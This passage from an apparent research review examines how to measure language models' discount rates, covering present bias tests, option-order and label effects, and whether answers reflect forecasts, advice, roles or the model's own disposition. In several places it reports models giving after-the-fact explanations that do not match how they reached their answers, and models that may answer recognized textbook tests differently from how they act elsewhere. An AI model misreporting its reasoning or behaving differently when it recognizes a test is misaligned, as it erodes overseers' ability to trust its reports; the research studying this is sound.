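| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 93% |

Taken at face value, the results imply that three of the four models have a β below about 0.91. GPT-4's consistency rules out a reversal at these amounts, but a 10% reward for waiting one day is so large that a model with a β of 0.95 would also choose consistently.

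The rates may be more extreme than the model's underlying probabilities, so a score of 100% may reflect only a moderate preference. The researchers set the temperature to 0.5, which turns a 75% chance of one letter into a 90% chance, and kept only the most likely words, up to a total of 90% of the probability. If the software applies the temperature first, as is common, a model with a 75% chance of choosing the $100 would choose it every time.

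This was the only one of the six preference questions that concerned time. Across all six, newer models gave human-like answers about 27 percentage points more often than older ones. On questions with a correct answer, such as probability problems, newer models were right more often. The researchers conjecture that training on human feedback moves models towards human preferences. Telling the models to think as rational investors who follow expected utility theory raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by only about 4 percentage points.

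### Two questions in one prompt, and a famous example

*Behavioral Economics of AI* put both questions in the same prompt because each run stood for one participant, who would answer both in a laboratory session. The model therefore had both pairs in context when it gave its first answer, and it also had that answer in context when it gave its second. The contrast between "today" and "30 days" could lead the model to answer the two questions differently, and a tendency to be consistent could lead it to answer them the same way, so the rates in the table could be too high or too low.

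Separate conversations avoid this. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used this design to test 20 models for 30 biases in management decisions. They wrote a control version and a treatment version of each question, asked for the two answers in independent calls, and repeated this in 200 business scenarios. A similar reversal test would compare how often the model takes the $100 when it is due today with how often it does so when it is due in 30 days. The difference between these rates would indicate present bias. Counting individual reversals would be misleading, because a model that answered at random would show the present-bias pattern in a quarter of all pairs and the opposite pattern in another quarter.

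The more serious difficulty is that the question is a textbook example, taken from the 2002 review by Frederick and colleagues, which uses these amounts and dates to illustrate hyperbolic discounting. Economics texts in a model's training data probably repeat the two pairs many times, together with the answer that people are supposed to give. In a transcript from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, a model's output identified a different discounting task as a classic experiment, cited David Laibson's work on hyperbolic discounting and described the model's goal as a believable, human-like response. We would therefore expect a 100% reversal rate from a model that completes a familiar example as well as from one with present bias. GPT-4's results show that familiarity doesn't force the textbook answer, since its training data presumably included the example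 too. A later section discusses such recognition in general.

Less familiar versions of the questions would help separate present bias from memorised answers. A researcher could offer $83 and $91, replace the delays with calendar dates, state that each option pays $0 on the other date, or put the second pair 17 or 52 days away, always asking each question in a separate conversation. Present bias should persist through these changes, apart from modest shifts like those they cause in people. A memorised answer might disappear, although a model that had learned that people are present-biased could reproduce the pattern with any numbers.

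### Asking again on a later date

Cheung describes asking people again when the later date arrives as the more direct test of present bias, but recommends it only where the robustness of present bias is a central question, because participants drop out. In Halevy's main experiment, 149 students completed the first part and 130 completed the second. A language model can't drop out, but it isn't clear what asking it again later would mean, because no time passes for it between conversations.

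Suppose the model's parameters and settings stay the same and the prompt mentions only relative times, such as "today" and "tomorrow". Asking question 3 on 31 March then means sending exactly the same text as question 1, so the model computes the same probabilities. Time invariance, which has to be tested in people, therefore holds by construction. Halevy's result then implies that the model's choices are stationary if and only if they are time consistent, so a researcher can test both properties on the same day. If the company updates the model between the two dates, the answers may change, but the updated model is a different respondent.

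The result no longer applies when the prompt includes a date. A researcher can put question 2 in a conversation that begins "Today is 1 March" and question 3 in another that begins "Today is 31 March". If the model plans to wait for the $110 in the first but takes the $100 in the second, its choices are time-inconsistent in Halevy's sense. This shows that the answer depends on the stated date, but not that a preference changed over time, because the model has neither lived through the month nor become short of cash. It may only be describing how a person would feel when the money is close at hand.

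Such a result could still matter in practice. A user might ask an assistant in March to hold an investment until April, and in a new conversation at the end of the month, the assistant might advise selling it a day early. The inconsistency would harm the user whether or not the model had experienced any delay.

The researcher also has to decide whether to include the earlier plan in the later conversation. Halevy didn't show students their first answers because seeing them might have encouraged students to repeat them. A fresh conversation likewise hides the plan from a model, but an assistant with a memory would normally see it. Running both versions would show whether a record of the plan is enough to prevent the reversal. On the earlier date, the researcher could also let the model commit to its choice for a small fee. An agent that foresaw its own present bias might pay, but one whose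 reversals came from imperfect foresight, as in Gabaix and Laibson's theory, would not.

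## Answers that depend on option order, labels and format

All the measures so far assume that a model's reply depends on the sums and dates in the question. Suppose instead that a model always picks the second option. A researcher asks it 20 times to choose between $100 today and $110 in a month, listing the $110 second in ten of the questions and first in the other ten. The model picks the $110 only when it comes second, so it chooses the later payment 50% of the time.

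A researcher who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that the model values the two payments equally, which implies a discount rate of 10% a month. But the figure would be 50% whatever the later payment was, so any amount the researcher tested would look like the indifference point. If the later payment were $150, for example, the implied rate would be 50% a month.

An indifferent model would also choose the later payment 50% of the time, but it would do so within each order. Splitting the answers by order therefore distinguishes indifference from a bias toward one position. Researchers who already reverse the options in half of their questions can do this without new data.

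*Sparks of Rationality* reports an order effect in a test of choices under uncertainty rather than over time. Models chose between an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls and an urn with an unknown mix. Most of them nearly always chose the known urn. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B seemed to have no preference, but it was largely following the order in which the options appeared.

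### Position bias or indifference?

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas between competing values. They collected 40 answers to each dilemma from each model, 20 with each assignment of the letters A and B to the options. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, even though B stood for a different option in each assignment. The researchers call a dilemma position-locked if a model's most frequent letter is the same under both assignments.

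Some dilemmas will look locked by chance. Twenty coin tosses produce a majority of heads or tails 82% of the time, so two sets of twenty both produce a majority 68% of the time, and the two majorities match in half of those cases. An indifferent model would therefore look locked on about 34% of the dilemmas, or roughly six of the 18. Opus was locked on 11 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 18, which is hard to attribute to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, too few to rule out indifference.

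The share of locked dilemmas also depended on how the researchers ran the model. It was 61% when they used Opus through a command-line program, 39% when they used it directly through the provider's programming interface, and 22% when they then turned reasoning on. Reasoning was off in the first two setups, so the software around a model can change how much position matters. A discount rate measured in one setup may not hold in another.

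*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets order effects more favourably, as a way for models to express indifference when a prompt forces them to choose. Its main evidence is that fitted preferences predict new choices much better when researchers average the two orders. Order effects are also rarer in larger models, which choose more decisively. The interpretation is plausible for close calls, where position can break the tie. But the better predictions show only that, when a model picks the same position in both orders, 50% summarizes its choices better than 0% or 100% does. That would be true whether the model found the options equally good or ignored them.

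Changing the amounts is a more direct test. A model that is indifferent between $100 today and $110 in a month should prefer the later payment when it rises to $200, whereas a model that habitually picks the second option should keep doing so.

Researchers can also include indifference as an answer option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal" and "Depends" to the two actions in a set of moral dilemmas, and the consistency tests in *Sparks of Rationality* allow the answer "Indifferent". Two transcripts from Qwen3-8B show that such answers need checking too. Offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow, the model calculated that $100 might earn about five cents overnight, so waiting was better. It then answered "Indifferent", partly because the question gave no interest rate. Offered $20 or $30 with no dates, it reasoned that an AI cannot receive money and settled on "Indifferent", but its final answer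 was the $30.

### Thirty models and one investment

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether option order affects how models choose between a sooner and a later reward. They tested 30 models, from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Every prompt offered either $20,000 in 6 months or a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in 10 years. The researchers listed the options in both orders and labeled them a and b or x and y. They also used eight framings, which varied who was deciding and how the model should reason. Each prompt stated either no deadline or one of nine, from a month to 50 years. Each combination appeared once, making 960 prompts per model.

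The table shows how often five of the models chose the later payment when there was no deadline.

| Model | Later payment listed second | Later payment listed first | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |

The last column suggests that Haiku and Sonnet lean slightly towards waiting. In fact, they mostly picked whichever option came second.

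The order of the options could greatly change an estimated discount rate. The two payments are nine and a half years apart, so someone indifferent between $20,000 sooner and $100,000 later has an annual discount rate of 18.5%. The rate is 33% if the later payment is $300,000, and 40% if it is $500,000. A researcher would put Sonnet's rate below 18.5% if they always listed the sooner payment first, and well above that if they always listed it second.

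Opus and GPT-5.4 were nearly stable, and both chose the later payment more often when it was larger, as discounting predicts. GPT-5.4 chose it in 62.5% of prompts at $100,000 and in every prompt at the two higher amounts. Taken at face value, this puts its discount rate close to 18.5%. But the 32 prompts at $100,000 form 16 pairs that differ only in the order of the options. The reported percentages imply that GPT-5.4 chose the later payment in both orders in eight pairs, chose the earlier payment in both orders in four, and changed its answer with the order in the other four. Even a fairly stable model can be sensitive to order and wording near its indifference point, and its answers there determine the estimate of its discount rate.

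Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was stable because it chose the later payment in at least 94% of prompts at every amount. This stability is less informative, because the test never came near an indifference point. A model that always picked the larger number would give almost the same answers.

The other changes had less consistent effects. Most models gave the same answers whether the options were labeled a and b or x and y, at least when the deadline matched one of the payment dates. The framing changed the share of choices for the later payment by more than 20 percentage points in some models and hardly at all in others.

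### When only one payment arrives in time

When the prompt sets a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so it is the right choice however patient the investor is. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose it 95% to 100% of the time. Most of the open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer chose it less than half the time. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-4B chose the later payment, which would miss the deadline, in 55% of the prompts with a one-year deadline, 82% with a two-year deadline and 92% with a five-year deadline.

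Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose correctly about half the time, which reflected the order of the options rather than uncertainty. With these three deadlines, it gave the same answer in both orders in at most 6% of pairs; in the rest, it picked whichever option came first. Without a deadline, order had hardly affected it. Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, choosing by position without a deadline and correctly with one. Option order can therefore affect a model's answers to one question but not another, even when the sums and dates are the same.

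Indifference between the options is a poor explanation for the Qwen model's answers here. The order of the options mattered almost as much when the later payment was $500,000 as when it was $100,000. If the model had been indifferent at one of these amounts, it should have had a preference at the other, unless the amount had no effect on its choice.

The Claude models chose the later payment in at most 3% of prompts for every deadline below ten years and in about 99% when the deadline was exactly ten years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute this to a cutoff rule ("under ten years, take the sooner payment") rather than to reasoning about which payment would arrive in time. When the deadline was 20 or 50 years, the smaller Claude models began to choose by the order of the options.

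Because the payment dates never changed, the data do not settle whether the models use a simple cutoff or check that a payment arrives before the deadline. Both rules predict the same choice for deadlines between one and five years. The results at longer deadlines are mixed. A model with a simple cutoff at ten years should keep choosing the later payment when the deadline is 20 or 50 years. A model that checks delivery should answer at those deadlines as if there were none, since both payments arrive in time, and without a deadline Haiku and Sonnet did follow option position. However, both payments also arrive within a deadline of exactly ten years, and the models almost always chose the later one in that case. They may have been matching the deadline to the nearest payment date.

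New dates would separate these explanations. In the table, the first row comes from the experiment, and the other three are possible additions.

| Payment dates | Deadline | Choice under a ten-year cutoff | Choice by nearest date | Payments that arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, 10 years | 5 years | sooner | sooner | sooner only |
| 6 months, 10 years | 8 years | sooner | later | sooner only |
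| 6 months, 4 years | 5 years | sooner | later | both |
| 6 months, 12 years | 11 years | later | later | sooner only |

### Letters and answer formats

Reversing the options often changes both the position and the label of each option. If the first option is always labeled A, a model that always picks the first option and a model that always answers A give identical replies. Relabeling the options x and y does not help if x always comes first.

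*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separates the effect of an option's position from the effect of its number. In questions with many options, it numbers them in reverse, so that the last option on the list has the lowest number. The models still favoured options near the top, and more strongly as the list grew, so the bias came from position rather than low numbers.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a more thorough procedure for pairs. It draws two random letters for each pair, shows the pair in both orders and under several wordings, and repeats every prompt. Each option keeps its letter when the order changes, so the reversal cancels the effect of position but not the effect of the letters. If a model tends to answer K, the option labeled K has an advantage. This advantage averages out only over many pairs, whereas a discount rate may depend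 on a few questions near the indifference point. It would therefore be safer to swap the letters as well, giving four versions of each question.

The direction of an order effect can also depend on the form of the answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models respond to pressure from users, reports small order effects for most models but large ones for GPT-5 mini. That model favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view in its own words. It favoured the last-listed option by 12.9 points in a forced choice and by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. A researcher therefore can't use the position bias measured in one-letter replies to correct yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Would you wait for the $110?"

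### Do choices follow the premium and the delay?

Even a model unaffected by order and letters may not be weighing money against time. Most of the choice surfaces fitted in *Sparks of Rationality* lacked the shape that discounting requires. The formula behind them is

P(later) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b_d × d + b_p × r))),

where d is the delay between the payments in days and r is the premium for waiting, as a fraction of the sooner payment. For a model that discounts, b_p is positive and b_d is negative. The premium at which it waits half the time is

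r = −(b₀ + b_d × d) / b_p,

which should rise with the delay. When the sooner payment is due today, the hyperbolic function predicts r = k × d, a straight line that starts at zero.

The line for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode sloped down instead. Qwen3-8B's line sloped up whether thinking was on or off, but the two lines differed and so implied different rates.

Position bias can't easily explain the downward slope for Qwen3-4B. The researchers presented most of the questions twice, in random order. If a model sometimes chose by position, its percentages would move towards 50% at every premium and delay, which would flatten the surface but not tilt it the wrong way.

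A model that waits more often when the sums are larger can also seem to be responding to the premium for waiting. In one of the paper's two sets of questions, the premium rises with the amounts, from 17% for a choice between $6 sooner and $7 later to 43% for a choice between $40 and $57. The other set reduces this problem by fixing the later payment at $25, $55 or $85 while the sooner one varies.

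*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) removes the overlap completely. It combines eight ratios between the two payments with 12 delays and multiplies both payments by each of eight factors, for 768 prompts. A ratio of 1.5, for example, could appear as $20 versus $30 and as $2,000 versus $3,000. If the answers change with the scale, the model may be reacting to particular numbers, or it may discount large sums less, as people do. The prompts always mention the immediate payment first, so anyone using this grid to estimate a discount rate would also need a version with the payments in the opposite order.

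### Checks before fitting a rate

Each of these checks removes some explanations for a model's answers and leaves others.

| Check | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders, reported separately | apparent indifference caused by position | stable habits, such as picking the larger number |
| Letters swapped independently of order | attraction to a particular letter | effects of wording common to every version |
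| Premium and delay varied separately | rules that ignore one of them | curved utility, market interest and doubt about payment |
| A dominated option | answers that ignore the content | rules that happen to avoid the worse option |
| Repeated sampling | chance variation between replies | any bias present in every reply |
| A choice model with position and noise terms | position bias and noise of the assumed form | dependence on that assumption |

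A dominated option is worse in every respect, such as $100 in a month when the alternative is $110 today. Almost nobody should choose it, however patient they are. A model that always picks the larger number would pass this test, so the researcher should also offer a choice between $100 today and $100 in a month, where the amounts are equal. When playing a heroin user, Qwen3-8B failed an equal-amount question by choosing to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately.

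Repeated sampling shows how strongly a model favours an option. *Sparks of Rationality* always took the most probable next word, so a 51% and a 99% probability of choosing to wait would produce the same answer. Its percentages are shares of different prompts, not of repeated answers to one prompt. In their study of repeated games, Abels and colleagues ran 100 scenarios ten times each to measure the variation in a model's choices, and another 400 once each to cover a wider range of situations. Repetition doesn't remove bias, though, so asking a thousand questions of the model that always picks the second option would only measure that bias more precisely.

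Their choice model includes a precision term and a lapse rate, which is the probability of choosing at random. For a choice between two dated payments, a researcher could add position:

P(later) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + e^(−(s × (V_later − V_sooner) + c × z))).

Here ε is the lapse rate, s is the precision, and c is the bias toward the second position. The variable z is 1 when the later payment comes second and −1 when it comes first. Dominated options help to estimate ε because low precision hardly matters when one option is far better. A model that lapses 10% of the time will still choose the worse option in about 5% of replies, in either order.

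Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers without a deadline illustrate this correction. If ε is zero, its 94% and 17% rates of choosing the later payment correspond to log-odds of 2.75 and −1.59. Half the difference, 2.17, is the effect of position, and the average, 0.58, is the preference for waiting. Without the position effect, the model would choose the later payment about 64% of the time, compared with 55% in the pooled data.

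The 64% figure depends on how position is assumed to affect Sonnet's choices. If Sonnet instead ignores the content in a fixed share of prompts and picks the second option, and order has no effect on the rest, that share would have to be 77%, the difference between 94% and 17%. In the remaining 23%, Sonnet would choose the later payment about 74% of the time (17/23). Both assumptions fit the two percentages perfectly, so we can't tell from the data whether the underlying figure is 64% or 74%. Abels and colleagues similarly warn that their own method does not guarantee a unique separation of preferences from decision-making.

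Larger premiums would help decide between the two versions. If position adds a fixed pull, a big enough premium should overcome it, and the gap between the orders should close. If the model ignores the content in 77% of prompts, the gap should stay at 77 points however large the later payment is. When a model picks the second option every time, a researcher can't recover a preference from its answers under either version, and would have to find a format or reasoning setting in which its choices respond to the money and the dates.

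## Whose preference the answer expresses

A model can pass every check in the previous section without revealing a preference of its own. Its answers may be the same whichever option comes first, and may respond to the premium and the delay exactly as a discount function predicts. But the question "$100 today or $110 in a month?" doesn't specify whose preference the model should give, so the fitted rate may not measure the model's own patience. The model could be predicting what a person would choose, giving advice, playing a role or expressing its own disposition.

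| The answer as | What determines it | Likely answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | what a typical person would choose | $100, since 82% of people took the earlier sum in the similar florin experiment |
| Advice | what would be best for the user | $110, since no savings account pays 10% a month |
| Role | what the persona in the prompt would choose | $100 for a tenant whose rent is due, $110 for a finance minister |
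| Disposition | a tendency that also guides the model's own actions | unknown without observing those actions |

Any of the four could produce an orderly discount curve, but only a disposition would be the model's own discounting. The same model might also move from one to another as the wording changes.

### How models account for their answers

In the appendix transcripts of *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, models explain their answers to the same price list in several ways. DeepSeek first wrote that at 14 cents "I would prefer to wait the extra 3 weeks". It wrote that it had no use for money and had estimated where a person would switch only after the researchers asked how it knew its preference. Gemini first cited a "personal valuation" but, after the same follow-up question, called its answer a hypothetical example of human behaviour.

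Another model, which answered 3, gave advice, writing that "you should switch" there if your own discount rate is below about 3.7% a week. Yet another defended an answer of 2 as the logical choice for a rational agent with a slight preference for larger rewards.

The models gave all of these explanations after answering. DeepSeek described the step from 14 to 20 cents as an increase of about 30%, when it is 43%, so it probably did not reach its answer by the calculation it gave. The follow-up question may also have prompted the disclaimers, if the companies trained their models to deny having preferences. But if the explanations are even roughly right, the price list measured forecasts in some models and advice in others, and a ranking of their discount factors mixes different quantities.

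Telling a model to answer as itself does not solve the problem. One of the study's instructions was to "completely act as an AI agent, or assistant". DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini gave patient answers, and the researchers concluded that these models consider themselves future-oriented. But acting as an AI is also a role, and the models could have learned it from the way people write about AI. A useful control would have them play a fictional robot or another company's assistant. If they were equally patient in those roles, their original answers would tell us little about how they see themselves.

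### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as survey participants

The early results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also came from models playing a role. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, which first appeared in 2023, Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh told the models to assume they were survey participants paid in tokens. The models sometimes objected that they had no preferences, so the researchers wrote the model's agreement into the conversation history before asking each question. All the answers they sampled therefore came from conversations in which the model had apparently accepted the role.

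Each question offered a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number one to 36 months later. The larger number corresponded to an annual interest rate of 5% to 200%. GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22% of the time on average, and the interest rate made almost no difference. Goli and Singh conclude that it chose whichever payment came sooner, but this only roughly fits the results, since a respondent who always did so would never choose the later payment.

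GPT-4 chose the later payment even less often, 16% of the time, though it did so more often when the interest rate was higher. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the share rose to 34.5% and the estimated discount rate fell. The researchers asked the questions in 22 languages and grouped the languages by how they express the future. German has a weak future tense because a speaker can say the equivalent of "I go to the cinema tomorrow", whereas English usually requires "will" or "going to". The table gives 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4's annual discount rate.

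| | Weak future tense (10 languages) | Strong future tense (12 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 172% to 195% | 195% to 221% |
| Reasoning first | 121% to 137% | 130% to 147% |

These rates were poor forecasts of human answers. When the amounts were in dollars instead of tokens, GPT-4's rate in English was 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in the human studies that Goli and Singh cite. When the amounts were in kroner and the language was Danish, its rate was 129%, compared with 25% and 28% in two Danish experiments. These results are for models from 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones.

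The language difference matches a published finding about people. The economist Keith Chen reported in 2013 that speakers of languages with a weak future tense save more and plan further ahead. GPT-4 may have reproduced that correlation from discussions of Chen's work, which its training text probably included, or it may have learned to write like German speakers who really are more patient. The second explanation seems a little more likely, since the prompt didn't mention grammar. Either way, the answers would reflect what GPT-4 had learned about people.

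The difference is also uncertain. If the two estimates are independent, the gap is about 2.8 standard errors without reasoning but only 1.7 with it. Pooling thousands of replies also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because there are only 22 languages and several are close relatives, such as Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. The ranking of the languages changed considerably with the model and the method, but it should have stayed similar if it reflected a stable fact about their speakers. Translation may have contributed too, because GPT translated the prompts itself and probably turned "tokens" into "chips" in some languages, since "chip" is among the common words in its translated replies.

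Varying the language of the prompt separately from the person it describes would help to explain the pattern. A researcher could ask in English what a German speaker in Berlin would choose, and in German what an English speaker in Chicago would choose. If the answers depended on the person, GPT-4 would be using what it learned in training about the two populations. If they depended on the language of the prompt, grammar or translation would be a better explanation.

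### Recognizing the experiment

Both DeepSeek and Gemini identified the price list as a classic experiment. This recognition hardly matters when a model gives advice, because a user is no worse off if the adviser has seen the question before. When a model plays a role, it may answer as the textbook subject would instead of as the character in the prompt. The answer may not reveal the model's own disposition at all, because how it responds to a familiar test may not match how it behaves elsewhere.

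A language model used to forecast people's choices can be accurate on questions it recognizes without being accurate on new ones. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a language model as a collection of identities that can mimic many people, but finds no reason to assume that it would still behave as they do in experiments missing from its training data. A model that reproduces the results of a famous discounting study may therefore fail to predict the results of a new one.

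One remedy is to disguise the task, as in the job-search prompts that the next section describes, just as experimenters often hide a study's purpose from human subjects so that they don't adjust their behaviour to suit it. However, Gui and Toubia argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023, revised 2025) that hiding the design from a model creates a new problem. The model infers a simulated subject's bank balance and past from the prompt, so they can change with the experimenter's offer, whereas a human subject's stay the same.

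They demonstrated this with grocery prices. When they raised a product's current price and asked GPT-4o mini to fill in what the customer had paid last time, it gave a higher past price. It also raised the price of the competing product. Each price change therefore also changed what the model assumed about the shopping situation. Simulated demand for 40 products first rose with price and then fell, whereas about 1,000 human respondents bought less as prices rose.

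The same thing could happen with dated payments. A model given "$150 in a month" instead of "$110 in a month" might infer that the payer is less reliable or that inflation is high. Its choices would then understate its response to the premium for waiting. A researcher could check for this by having the model fill in the chance of payment and the inflation rate beside each amount.

Stating these facts in the prompt only partly solves the problem, because the model may give them too much weight. When Gui and Toubia stated the competing product's price, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. In another test, Gui and Toubia gave the model increasingly detailed descriptions of real survey respondents, including their measured discount rates and present bias, and prediction errors fell at first and then rose.

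Gui and Toubia recommend disclosing the experimental design to the model instead. In their revised prompt, they explained that the price was random and that the customer did not know this. Prediction error fell for every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. But they also changed the model's role from "a customer" to "an expert in predicting customer behavior", so some of the improvement may come from directly asking for a forecast. Testing two more prompts would separate the effects, one with the model as an expert who doesn't know the design and one with it as a customer who does.

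The choice between disguise and disclosure depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Disclosure is better for forecasts, since the prompt must make clear which question the model is answering. Disguise is better for dispositions, because the prompt used for disclosure is about what somebody else would do, but the researcher must check what else the model infers from each offer.

### Predicting what people prefer

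Newer models forecast human choices much better than those early results suggest. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories that varied in income, age at death and other details. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4 agreed with a random person about 66% of the time when it answered directly (0.33) and 68% when it reasoned first (0.36).

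A model can match people's choices more often than another person would, without unusual insight. If 71% of people choose one story, two random people agree 59% of the time, but a forecaster who always names the more popular story agrees with 71% of people. GPT-5.4 appears to behave like such a forecaster. When answering directly, it gave the same answer to a repeated pair 92% of the time. If it had imitated a different random American each time, its answers would have matched only about as often as two people's do. The researchers estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs.

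The model made its predictions before the human results were published, so it could not have recalled them, though it could have recalled related research, such as studies of the extra pay for dangerous jobs. Predicting choices well did not guarantee accurate trade-offs. GPT-5.4's answers implied giving up 44% more income for a longer life than the human estimate when it answered directly, and 126% more when it reasoned first, even though reasoning improved its predictions. A discount rate is the same kind of trade-off, so a model could predict most people's choices between payments on different dates and still imply the wrong rate.

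The task is worded like a question about the model. The prompt describes the model as an adult American and asks which life it would prefer "for yourself", and the direct answers complete a sentence that begins "I prefer". But Abdel Haq and colleagues claim only that the answers carry information about human preferences. Supplying a respondent's age, family situation and attitudes, including attitudes to time, did not noticeably improve the match, so GPT-5.4 seems to have predicted a typical American better than any particular one.

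Detailed roles have had mixed success elsewhere too. In *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* (2026), eight models answered a global survey of patience and five other preferences while playing about 70,000 of its original respondents. Their answers modestly matched those of the people they played, and they reproduced many differences by age, gender and cognitive ability, but they matched national averages less well. The increase in k under the heroin persona in the study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues likewise measures how well a model portrays a kind of person.

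### Choosing for a user

Advice may depend on what the model believes about the user. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had five models manage a user's appointments and varied the user's country across 193 countries. The user had just arrived for an appointment and could be paid $1 to $25 to wait 60 minutes. The researchers instructed the model to decide for the user, who had no other commitments that day. They estimated the payment at which each model began to accept.

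On average, the models required $12.20 for users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa. The gap was proportionally largest for GLM-5.2, which required $6.30 in Europe and $1.10 in Africa. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a country's mean income accounted for more than 80% of the variation. Scores for human patience accounted for less than 30% in every model. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro thus seem to price an hour by what the user could earn. This follows a recognizable economic argument, but it means accepting less money for poorer users' time.

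Some of the results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Under two versions, the amount Mistral-Large-3 required averaged between about $9 and $18 for each continent. Under a third, the model required the maximum of $25 in all 193 countries.

He and colleagues call these time preferences, but the task measures the value of waiting time rather than how delayed money is discounted. The user loses an hour in a waiting room, whereas someone who takes $110 in a month instead of $100 today can spend the month as they like. At a discount rate of 10% a year, an hour's delay reduces the value of $100 by about a tenth of a cent, so discounting could not explain asking for even $1 to wait.

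The discount rates in *EconEvals* also describe the models' advice, because the models were choosing for a user. The rates matter to anyone who follows that advice, whether or not the models would be as patient when pursuing a task of their own.

### Why accurate forecasts and good advice leave the model's own discounting open

Suppose two models both predict that 70% of Americans would take $100 today over $110 in a month, but when they manage a budget themselves, one always waits for the larger sum and the other spends immediately. No number of forecasting questions would tell them apart. Asking for advice has the same problem. Two models might both recommend the $110 because a savings account would pay less than $10 in interest on $100 over a month, and still behave differently when their own later steps depend on waiting. Identification fails again because the model's own discount factor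 has no effect on the answer.

Training on human writing may give a model human-like dispositions as well as the ability to predict people. But a good forecast is not evidence of those dispositions, because a model with only the ability to predict people would make the same forecast.

Reading a model's probabilities directly removes the noise from sampling, but the researcher still has to establish whose preference they express. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the difference between a model's scores for two options as a difference in their utility, and argues that a model's preferences are in this sense easier to inspect than a person's. If a model gives the $100 a probability of 70%, the difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. But the 70% might instead be a prediction that seven people in ten would take the $100.

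### Self, user and stranger

A researcher could begin by asking the model, in separate conversations, which of two payments it would choose, which the user should choose, and which a randomly selected adult would choose. Varying the later amount gives an indifference point for each question. Suppose the later payment comes in a month and the indifference points are $124 for the model, $101 for the user, and $125 for the randomly selected adult. The model's answer about itself then looks like a forecast of what a person would choose, whereas an indifference point of $101 would have made it look like advice.

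Similar numbers could be a coincidence, so the next step is to vary one fact at a time and see whether the self answer changes. Each change listed in the table should mainly affect one kind of answer.

| Change to the prompt | Answer that should move |
|---|---|
| A survey finds that most adults wait, or that most do not | forecast |
| The user's savings account pays 0.2% a month, or 2% | advice |
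| The persona's rent is due tomorrow, or is already paid | role |
| Waiting helps with the model's own later steps, or does not | disposition |

Answers to the stranger version should be checked against real human answers, and answers to the user version should change with the savings rate. If either check fails, a match with the self version is weak evidence of whose preference the model is expressing. If all three versions give the same indifference point whatever the facts, the model is probably applying a single rule, such as a fixed minimum premium. A control prompt with an irrelevant survey or interest rate would show whether the model is only reacting to an extra number.

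To observe a model's disposition, a researcher has to let the model act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models rank tasks and also perform the ones they chose. The models showed stable tendencies, such as choosing to explain a concept over giving relationship advice. Those choices were between kinds of task, but a researcher could add a delay. If a model reliably chooses a certain kind of task, the researcher could let it choose between one such task in its next reply and two of them ten replies later, with the same neutral work in between.

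Even then, the model might be playing a diligent assistant who does what it expects the user to want. The researcher would therefore need to repeat the test with different users, personas and stated purposes. A trade-off that stayed roughly the same across all of these would be much better evidence of the model's own discounting than any answer about dollars.

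## Telling discounting from shallow planning in multi-step tasks

An AI agent that repairs a program or manages a budget makes many choices, and each one changes what it can do later. A discount factor estimated from these choices seems closer to how the agent actually behaves than one estimated from asking whether it prefers a smaller sum now or $110 in a month.

In a multi-step task, the model has to work out the later consequences of its choices itself. If it doesn't, it acts like a model that has worked them out and gives them no weight. Single dated choices largely avoid this problem because they state both consequences, as in a choice between $100 today and $110 in a month. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use such choices partly to isolate preference from effort, attention and planning.

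### Short horizons and low weights

*Human irrationality* (2021), a study of how people's mistakes affect attempts to infer their goals, models both a discounting agent, which plans fully but has a low discount factor, and a shallow planner, which counts every reward within h steps in full and ignores later rewards. The two act identically when the discount factor is 0 and the horizon h is one step.

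Discounting and shallow planning lead to different choices when neither is extreme. Suppose an agent can take 10 points now or a larger number three steps later. With a discount factor of 0.5 per step, it waits for anything above 80 points. If its planning horizon ends before the third step, it takes the 10 points however large the later reward is.

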